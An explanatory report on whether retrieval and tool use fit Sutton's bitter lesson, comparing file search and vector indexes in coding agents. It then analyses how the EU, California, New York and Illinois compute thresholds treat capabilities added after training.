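This is the weakest of the three arguments. An encyclopedia also contains what people have discovered, stored on disk instead of in the weights. Sutton wanted methods that find and capture the complexity of the world, and an agent that looks up a date and loses it when the conversation ends hasn't captured anything. The argument is stronger for tools that produce new results, as when Qwen3-8B calculated the roots of several polynomials to test a guess.

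### The case that it conflicts with the lesson

Developers of retrieval systems choose many things by hand, including the length of the chunks, the formula that ranks them, the tools a model gets and the inputs each tool accepts. Even *CodeGrep*, which learned its search strategy, has three fixed tools chosen for "mirroring how a developer navigates" unfamiliar code. Sutton warned against building our ideas about how we think into AI systems in this way.

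The tools themselves are stored human work. People wrote the encyclopedia and worked out the procedure a calculator follows. On Sutton's account, such work should help for a while and then hold back progress.

Defenders of offloading can answer that people wrote the pretraining text too, so if human authorship counts against a datastore, it also counts against a closed-book model trained on the same pages. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that scaling parameters follows the bitter lesson and retrieval violates it, but it doesn't answer Sutton, who has doubts about both.

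They have a better answer about calculators. Sutton objected to building theories of how minds work into AI systems, and a calculator contains no such theory. He also counted the 1997 chess program's "special hardware and software" as part of the winning approach, so he evidently did not object to engineering that lets a general method use more computation.

Learning has already replaced some of the hand-made parts. Retrievers that compare vectors learn what counts as similar, Atlas trained its retriever and language model together, and search agents write their own queries. RETRO's special architecture gave way to ordinary models with passages in the prompt, roughly as a reader of the essay would have guessed, though mainly for practical reasons. But the replacement is far from complete. On half a million company documents, BM25, a hand-made keyword-ranking formula that has been in use for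 a long time, still beat a learned vector retriever by a wide margin.

### Coding agents that search files directly

Developers of some coding agents dropped a prebuilt index and let the model search instead. To fix a bug in a large program, an agent first has to find the relevant code. One method, often called semantic search, is to retrieve it from a vector index of the code.

The other method gives the model the file tools that programmers use, so nothing has to be built in advance. `grep` lists every line that matches a pattern, `glob` lists files whose names match one, and a third tool opens a file. The model might search for "login", read the function it finds, and then search for the name of another function called there.

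Anthropic's Claude Code uses the file tools. According to AI Engineer (2026), a written account of a conference talk, its creator, Boris Cherny, has said that early versions used retrieval with a local vector database, but that letting the model search worked better. *Claude Code Doesn't Index Your Codebase. Here's What It Does Instead*, a post on Vadim's blog, quotes another Claude engineer as saying that model-driven search won "by a lot, and this was surprising." Anthropic doesn't appear to have published scores from this comparison.

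Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* also argues, on practical grounds, that an index can't keep up when thousands of engineers are changing the code. It may return a function that the team renamed two weeks ago, with no sign that the result is out of date. File search always works on the current code.

Claude Code's developers connect this choice with Sutton's essay. Traces' *Summary* of a podcast with Cherny reports that the team keeps a framed copy on the wall. They expect the next model to erase any improvement of 10% to 20% from scaffolding, meaning the hand-written software around a model. In The Pragmatic Engineer, Cherny distinguishes giving a model tools it can run freely, which he favors, from making it one component of a larger system, which he doesn't. On that view, the important difference is whether the model or the developer decides what to do next.

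Other companies have kept their indexes. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in November 2025 that semantic search made its agent 12.5% more accurate on a test of finding information in code. ZenML's *Enhancing AI Coding Agent Performance with Custom Semantic Search* says that the share of the agent's code that users kept rose by only 0.3%, or 2.6% in large codebases. AI Engineer points out that such averages include many requests that didn't need semantic search, which dilutes the effect.

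By June 2026, Cursor's documentation, as copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026), described an agent that chooses `grep` to find a specific name, and semantic search followed by `grep` to answer a question about what the code does. In a forum thread, *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*, someone who appears to work for Cursor wrote that the agent now relies mainly on `grep` and reading files, especially with newer models tuned for that. This fits the Claude Code team's expectation, though it also means Cursor trained its models to use the simpler tools.

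GitHub did the opposite and added semantic search to an agent that had been using tools like `grep`. *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) reports that tasks then took 2% less time, with no change in quality. GitLab has also made its vector search available to its agent, according to GitLab's *Semantic Code Search* (2026).

### Tests of indexes against file search

In *Code Isn't Memory*, Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report the most careful test on code. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they ran three setups three times each on 91 programming tasks in Go, Java and Python. Two setups used their agent, SuperCoder, with and without its index, which combines vectors, keywords and a map of which functions call which. The third used OpenCode, a separate agent that relies on file search. The middle column shows how often the first five files the agent turned to included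 at least one it needed.

| Agent | Found a needed file | Solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| SuperCoder with index | 84.5% | 50.4% |
| SuperCoder without index | 44.3% | 41.9% |
| OpenCode, file search only | 75.3% | 45.3% |

The index clearly helped SuperCoder, partly by making up for its weak use of file search. Without the index, SuperCoder was far worse than OpenCode at finding files, even though both had `grep`. With it, SuperCoder led OpenCode by 5.1 points in solved tasks, which could be chance (p = 0.087). The indexed agent also cost less, at $2.30 per solved task compared with $2.92. Those costs cover calls to the language model and apparently leave out building the index. Bhola and colleagues work for SuperCoder's developer, though they released their results database for others to check.

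The experiment used only one model, so it couldn't test the prediction the Claude Code team is relying on, that such gains disappear as models improve. Testing that would require using the same index with several generations of models.

File search has also outperformed vector retrieval outside programming. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the BrowseComp-Plus documents as plain files. It answered 80.0% of the questions correctly using terminal commands, compared with 69.0% using a vector retriever, and cost 29% less to run. The model answered 176 questions correctly only with file search and 76 only with the retriever. For 142 of those 176, the retriever had found at least one of the documents needed, so file search helped mostly by letting the model search for exact words inside a document and check details.

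The two Sonnet agents ran in different software, and Claude Code may be better at managing a long search. But a smaller experiment with GPT-5.4 nano suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. On 100 questions, the model scored 45% with the vector retriever and 61% with only `grep` and file reading in a minimal setup, using about the same number of tool calls. Unrestricted shell commands raised the score to 73% but took almost twice as many calls.

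*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) found that the advantage depends on details that have little to do with retrieval. The researchers tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 116 questions about long chat histories. When search results went straight into the model's context, `grep` beat vector search in all ten, by between 2 and 23 points. When the results went into a file that the model had to open, vector search won in five. With `grep`, GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the only change was putting the results in a file. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with `grep` in the researchers' own software and 76.7% in Claude Code.

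Their own software also started each question with 15 results from a vector search, even in the runs that tested `grep`. So its high scores don't show that an agent can work without vector search.

### Large collections

File search takes more computation as a collection grows, because `grep` reads everything it searches. When Li and colleagues doubled their collection from 100,000 to 200,000 documents, the number of tool calls per question rose from 38.5 to 86.9 and accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000 documents, accuracy fell to 37.5%, and 20 of the 100 test questions reached the limit on tool calls. *GrepSeek* notes that this kind of search can take up to an hour per query with a large model.

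*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) attributes the cause to a lack of priorities, since an unrestricted search may treat every file as equally promising. As a remedy, it describes bringing back a relevance score to decide where the agent looks first. jxnl.co's *Why Grep Beat Embeddings in Our SWE-Bench Agent* (2025), an account of lessons from the coding company Augment, reaches a similar position. Simple tools are easy to maintain and let the agent recover from a bad search by trying another, but they scale poorly to large codebases and work poorly on ordinary prose. The article suggests adding a good embedding model to the agent's tools.

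Vector indexes and model-driven search both use learning and computation, so the story of a hand-built index losing to a general model doesn't fit the bitter lesson very well. A vector index relies on a neural network trained on large amounts of text, whereas `grep` is a hand-written program from the 1970s that compares characters. Cursor went further and trained its embedding model on records of agents at work, according to ZenML. An index does its computation in advance, hence the term "cached compute" for embeddings in the talk that AI Engineer describes. Model-driven search does its computation for each question. Model-driven search is often better for a codebase that changes hourly, and an index for a large, stable archive.

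The change in who plans the search does fit the lesson. In early RAG, a developer fixed the sequence of steps, whereas in all the agents above, the model chooses them. Better models choose better steps without anyone rewriting the software.

### Sutton on language models in 2025

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton about the widespread view that large language models are an example of the bitter lesson. Sutton said that they use massive computation and will keep improving with it "up to the limits of the Internet," but that they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

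Sutton uses "learning from experience" to mean that a system has a goal, tries things and sees what works. He doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal, because it changes nothing in the world. Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that researchers can always start from human knowledge in principle, but that in practice they get locked into it.

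Retrieval from a fixed collection doesn't meet this standard, since it adds more human text. A search agent trained by reinforcement learning comes closer because it has a goal, acts, and gets a reward that depends on the result. But its learning stops when training ends, and Sutton wants learning to continue for as long as the system is in use.

Sutton agrees with the supporters of offloading that the world is too big for anyone to teach a system everything in advance, such as how a particular client likes to work. Retrieval deals with this by keeping the information in documents and fetching it when needed. Sutton would rather the system kept learning, so that what it picks up "just goes into the weights." He therefore objects to today's models for a different reason than the limit reading gives. He accepts weights as a place for knowledge but thinks it's wrong to train them once and then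 freeze them.

Sutton also called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history that needn't hold for the next 70. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said he still expects language models to reach human-level AI first, and that the systems they then build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

The scaling hypothesis is narrower than the bitter lesson because it concerns only neural networks. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by Gwern Branwen, describes two versions. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they need only train larger networks for more sophisticated behavior to emerge. In the weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, researchers still have to invent the right algorithms and build a mind module by module, though each module can be very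 large.

Neither definition mentions tools. The weak version could include them, since a retriever or a calculator could be one more module, but Branwen had in mind modules modeled on parts of the mammalian brain.

The strong version is a greater challenge to the case for tools, as Branwen's discussion of arithmetic shows. A network can memorize tens of thousands of sums, but not all the arithmetic in a collection of text the size of the internet. With enough data, the simplest way to predict the text is to learn how to add. If so, a large enough model shouldn't need a calculator. Models do learn the rules of arithmetic, as this argument predicts, but they also need enough computation to apply them, and the amount grows with the length of the numbers. GPT-5 got most long multiplications wrong until it was allowed to reason at length.

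In the essay, Branwen describes GPT as "Not the whole picture, but a big part" of general AI and expects developers to plug such models into larger systems. A supporter of the strong hypothesis can therefore accept tools without contradiction, as long as models learn to use them through training.

Philosophers have used the same labels differently. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) defines the weak version as the claim that errors fall as a power law of compute, and the strong version as the claim that new abilities appear unexpectedly as errors fall. They argue that only the weak version is falsifiable, because the strong one doesn't predict which abilities will appear or when. By the same reasoning, a large gain from tools can't refute the strong version, because its supporters can always say that a larger model would have managed without tools.

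Some early believers in the hypothesis have since changed their emphasis. Branwen named Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, as one of those who took it seriously. In November 2025, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said another age of research would follow, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

### Parameters or computation

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating two claims. One is that a large enough closed-book model can do whatever a model with retrieval or tools can do. The other is that more computation is enough as long as general methods use it, whether in training, in reasoning at test time or in running a program. Sutton defended something like the second claim but never the first. His chess example is about using more computation during play, not storing more parameters.

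The main arguments about offloading bear on the two claims differently:

| Argument | Parameters suffice | Computation spent by general methods suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Storing rare facts in weights takes far more compute than looking them up | Makes it very expensive | No conflict, if learned retrieval is a general method |
| Ten million checks with no shortcut take a billion times more operations in text than in code | Counts against it | No conflict, since a processor can run any program |
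| OpenAI's model won IMO gold in 2025 without tools | Weak support, because it also used a lot of test-time compute | Support |
| People choose chunk sizes, ranking formulas and tool lists by hand | No bearing | Counts against it until learning replaces them |
| Today's weather and private files are in no training set | Counts against it | Counts against it, unless the method can gather information |

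The last row is the only one in which both claims depend on outside information. No amount of computation will reveal the name of a function in a private codebase that the system can't open. Sutton's research program allows for this because its agents learn by acting on the world and observing what happens. Reading a file is one such observation, whether the result ends up in the agent's context window or its weights.

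## Training-compute thresholds and capability added after training

Several laws identify the most powerful AI models by how much computation went into training them. Retrieval and tools add capability after training, so a model below a legal threshold may be able to do what lawmakers expected only from models above it.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, about 17 times Chinchilla's training compute. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, the figure in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reported that only a handful of models had reached the higher threshold by mid-2026, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

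### What counts in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the large-scale risks it poses, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which computation counts towards a model's training compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that directly contributes to changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning on tool use therefore counts. The model's attempts during this training probably count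 too, since developers have to include the computation used to generate private training data, even data they discard. They can leave out the training of a separate reward model.

Computation used to run a model doesn't count toward the Act's training-compute threshold, because the Act's explanatory text covers only activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment". For a system like WebGPT, a developer would have to count the reinforcement learning but not the best-of-64 sampling, which improved the answers more.

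The guidelines don't mention datastores. Building one arguably contributes to a model's capabilities but leaves its parameters unchanged, so the compute used probably doesn't count toward the threshold, especially if the developer builds the datastore after the model's release. Counting it would make almost no difference, because indexing all of MassiveDS took 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 0.005% of the EU threshold.

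A datastore can also hold text that took far more computation to generate than to index, as Wu and colleagues' collection of problem-solving procedures did. If a developer generates such text privately and trains a model on it, the computation used to generate it counts toward the model's training compute. The guidelines don't make clear whether that computation counts if the model only looks the text up.

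### What counts in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications".

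New York's RAISE Act originally used a different definition. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes a version that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. That version also covered smaller models trained to imitate such a model, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models.

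Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties begin in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the engrossed bill (the text before final passage), and it counts the same kinds of training as California's law does.

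All three states therefore count the compute used for reinforcement learning on tool use. A datastore is harder to classify. It could be a "material modification", but the two examples before that phrase both change a model's weights, and a datastore does not. None of the definitions mentions compute used when the model runs.

| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Takes effect | Reinforcement learning on tool use | Building a datastore | Computation at use |
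|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |

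### Tools that another company adds

Many retrieval systems come from companies that didn't train the underlying model. Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training. If the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

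Adding retrieval or tools usually takes far less compute than that. Putting documents in a prompt requires no training. Even InstructRetro, which trained a finished model on another 100 billion tokens with retrieval, added only about a tenth to the original compute. A company can therefore greatly change what a model can do without taking on the duties of a model provider, although it may have other duties as the provider of an AI system. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test and expects more to do so as companies use more compute on them.

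### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements in a unit that regulators can compare with a threshold. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is the same as a compute multiplier. They ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, so they could often give only a lower bound. These were their estimates for retrieval and tools:

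| System | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% |
| WebGPT | about 13 on long answers to questions | about 0.01% |
| RETRO's retrieval added to a finished model | 43 on Wikitext-103; 8 to 17 on web pages; almost none on two other tests | under 3.3% |

Most of these numbers are probably too high. The Toolformer estimate depends on a comparison with GPT-3, and the mathematics tests put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The figure of 43 comes from Wikitext-103, where RETRO's datastore contained near-copies of the test text. The WebGPT estimate rests on the finding that training on eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than increasing the parameters from 13 billion to 175 billion. That estimate doesn't compare a model with and without a browser.

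Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual estimates but thought together they showed the typical size of the benefit. They warned that researchers tend to choose tests that favor their own method, and that a high estimate may only mean extra training compute does little to improve results on a particular test. They considered the measure meaningless for tasks that no unaided model can do.

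Fang and colleagues' multipliers for retrieval on MMLU, which ranged from 2.9 to 7.2, are better evidence because they come from a single model family.

### A model just below the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, and gives it a good datastore. Applying the multiplier of 2.9 that Fang and colleagues calculated for their largest model gives

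4 × 10²⁴ × 2.9 ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With retrieval, the model would match the MMLU score of a closed-book model above the threshold. The EU would presume high-impact capabilities for the closed-book model but not for the model with retrieval.

This example is only an illustration. MMLU is a single benchmark, and the difference in scores is small. On Fang and colleagues' fitted curve, a closed-book model scores 84.0% at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 86.7% at 1.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The multiplier might also be lower here, because they measured it on a model with less than a fifth of the compute in this example, and it was falling as their models grew. But the simpler curve fitted to the same scores gives a multiplier of about 5, which would raise the equivalent compute to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

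The effect is much larger for obscure facts, on which Llama 3.1 8B with an index of Wikipedia far outscored the closed-book Llama 3.1 405B. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute only after more than 200 trillion tokens, compared with about 4 trillion for a model with 405 billion parameters.

However, lawmakers worry more about tools that let a model act, for instance by running code or using other people's websites, than about its ability to find obscure facts. The Illinois General Assembly's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes information that people can get in much the same form from sources other than an AI model, so by that standard, retrieving public web pages adds little risk in itself. MMLU scores barely measure how well a model can use tools to act.

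### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the most detailed case for the thresholds. They accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but all three correlations are imperfect. But developers can estimate compute before training starts, cloud companies can check it without seeing the model, and a developer can't easily reduce it without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. The results of that examination should determine which safeguards a model needs.

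They would count only pretraining, because scaling laws describe the effects of pretraining compute, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and remeasuring after every round of fine-tuning would be a burden. The EU and the three states chose to count later training too. That choice looks better now than it would have in 2024, because developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning to teach models reasoning and tool use.

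The researcher Sara Hooker argues that fixed compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). The paper lists retrieval among the techniques that can change a model's risks without more training compute, along with step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of many answers.

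Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, since regulators can use them to trigger scrutiny without treating them as a final measure of risk. This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because further testing can clear them, but less well for dangerous models below it, because the threshold does not trigger testing for them.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that test-time compute could undermine the thresholds altogether. Earlier research suggested that using ten times as much compute on a task often helps as much as using 3 to 10 times as much in pretraining. From this, Ord derives a rule of thumb:

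effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of test-time compute.

If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) the usual test-time compute, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute is below every threshold in the table.

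Ord's real-world example is OpenAI's Deep Research, a search agent. In early 2025 he thought it might well outperform a system pretrained with 10²⁶ FLOP while technically remaining below that threshold.

Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. Many methods for using more test-time compute stop helping at some point, and the gains are largest on tasks with answers that are easy to check. The extra compute is also expensive, so people may use it only for a few important tasks. That would still concern a regulator, since one of those tasks could be a cyberattack.

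### Whether the ranking survives

Tools help large models too. Heim and Koessler point out that some improvements made after pretraining work better on larger models. They doubt that such improvements will let a model match one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. If they are right, the models with the most training compute will remain the most capable, even though all models have become more capable than one would expect from their training compute.

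The evidence supports this when every model has the same tools. Fang and colleagues' five models kept their order when all used retrieval, although the gap between the smallest and largest narrowed from 27.6 points to 21.3. On BrowseComp-Plus, the larger gpt-oss model beat the smaller one at every effort setting, but the smaller one scored higher when it searched much more than the larger one. The ranking is therefore less reliable when some developers have better tools than others or spend more on each question.

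How much the ranking of models matters depends on a law's purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, and the European Commission says this definition doesn't refer to a fixed level. If tools improve all models by a similar amount, the same models remain the most capable, and training compute still identifies them.

The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk in terms of absolute harm, with a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If tools enable a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP to contribute to such an incident, the greater capability of larger models doesn't make it any safer.

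### Testing models with their tools

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing for dangerous capabilities with the best available improvements, and treating the results as a lower bound because better improvements may follow. A closed-book test could miss most of what a search agent can do.

The EU comes closest to requiring this. Developers of models above the threshold have to evaluate them, and those who argue that their model lacks high-impact capabilities are "strongly advised" to describe its expected tool use. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, also agree to test their models with software and tools like those the models will have when deployed. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act.

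The Illinois bill requires large developers to explain how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It doesn't require the model to have tools during the assessment. However, the risks it lists include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The bill also covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model materially contributed. A developer could hardly assess those risks without giving the model tools.

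California came close to adopting a more explicit rule in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill defined "post-training modification" to include giving a model "access to tools or data". An early draft, titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to consider possible modifications before they started training. To declare a model safe, they would have had to rule out hazardous capabilities with a reasonable margin.

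### Safety margins

Regulators can also allow for future tools by setting the threshold lower than today's models seem to require. Heim and Koessler suggest setting it about ten times lower. That margin would cover all of Fang and colleagues' multipliers for retrieval, but not the thousandfold gain in Ord's example.

A lower threshold also covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶. By that estimate, a state that lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to the EU's 10²⁵ would have about twice as many models to oversee.

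Developers can instead build the margin into their tests. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only 10% of its attempts. The EU's Code of Practice also asks signatories for a safety margin, partly because a model's capabilities may improve after testing. This margin is less of a burden than a lower threshold because developers don't have to test more models, but it protects only against risks from models they already have to test.

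### Checking again after release

In the EU, the developer of a model above the threshold must keep assessing its risks for as long as the model is in use. The European Commission treats any later development by the same developer as part of the same model, so the developer can't avoid these duties by adding a search engine after release.

An Illinois bill requires a developer to publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The bill leaves large developers to explain in their own safety frameworks which changes count as substantial, so one company might include a new set of tools and another only changes to the weights. From 2028, independent auditors will check each year whether large developers comply.

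### Models that stay below the threshold

The three states combine compute with company size. New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with a revenue test. All three states now define large developers as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and these developers have the most duties.

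The revenue test spares small companies, but it doesn't extend coverage to models trained with less compute, because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company with billions in revenue could give excellent tools to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and remain outside all three laws.

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The criteria, set out in an annex to the EU AI Act, include the model's capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can access. The Commission could designate the model with the datastore in the example above, but it would first have to find out about the model, because developers have no duty to report models below the threshold.
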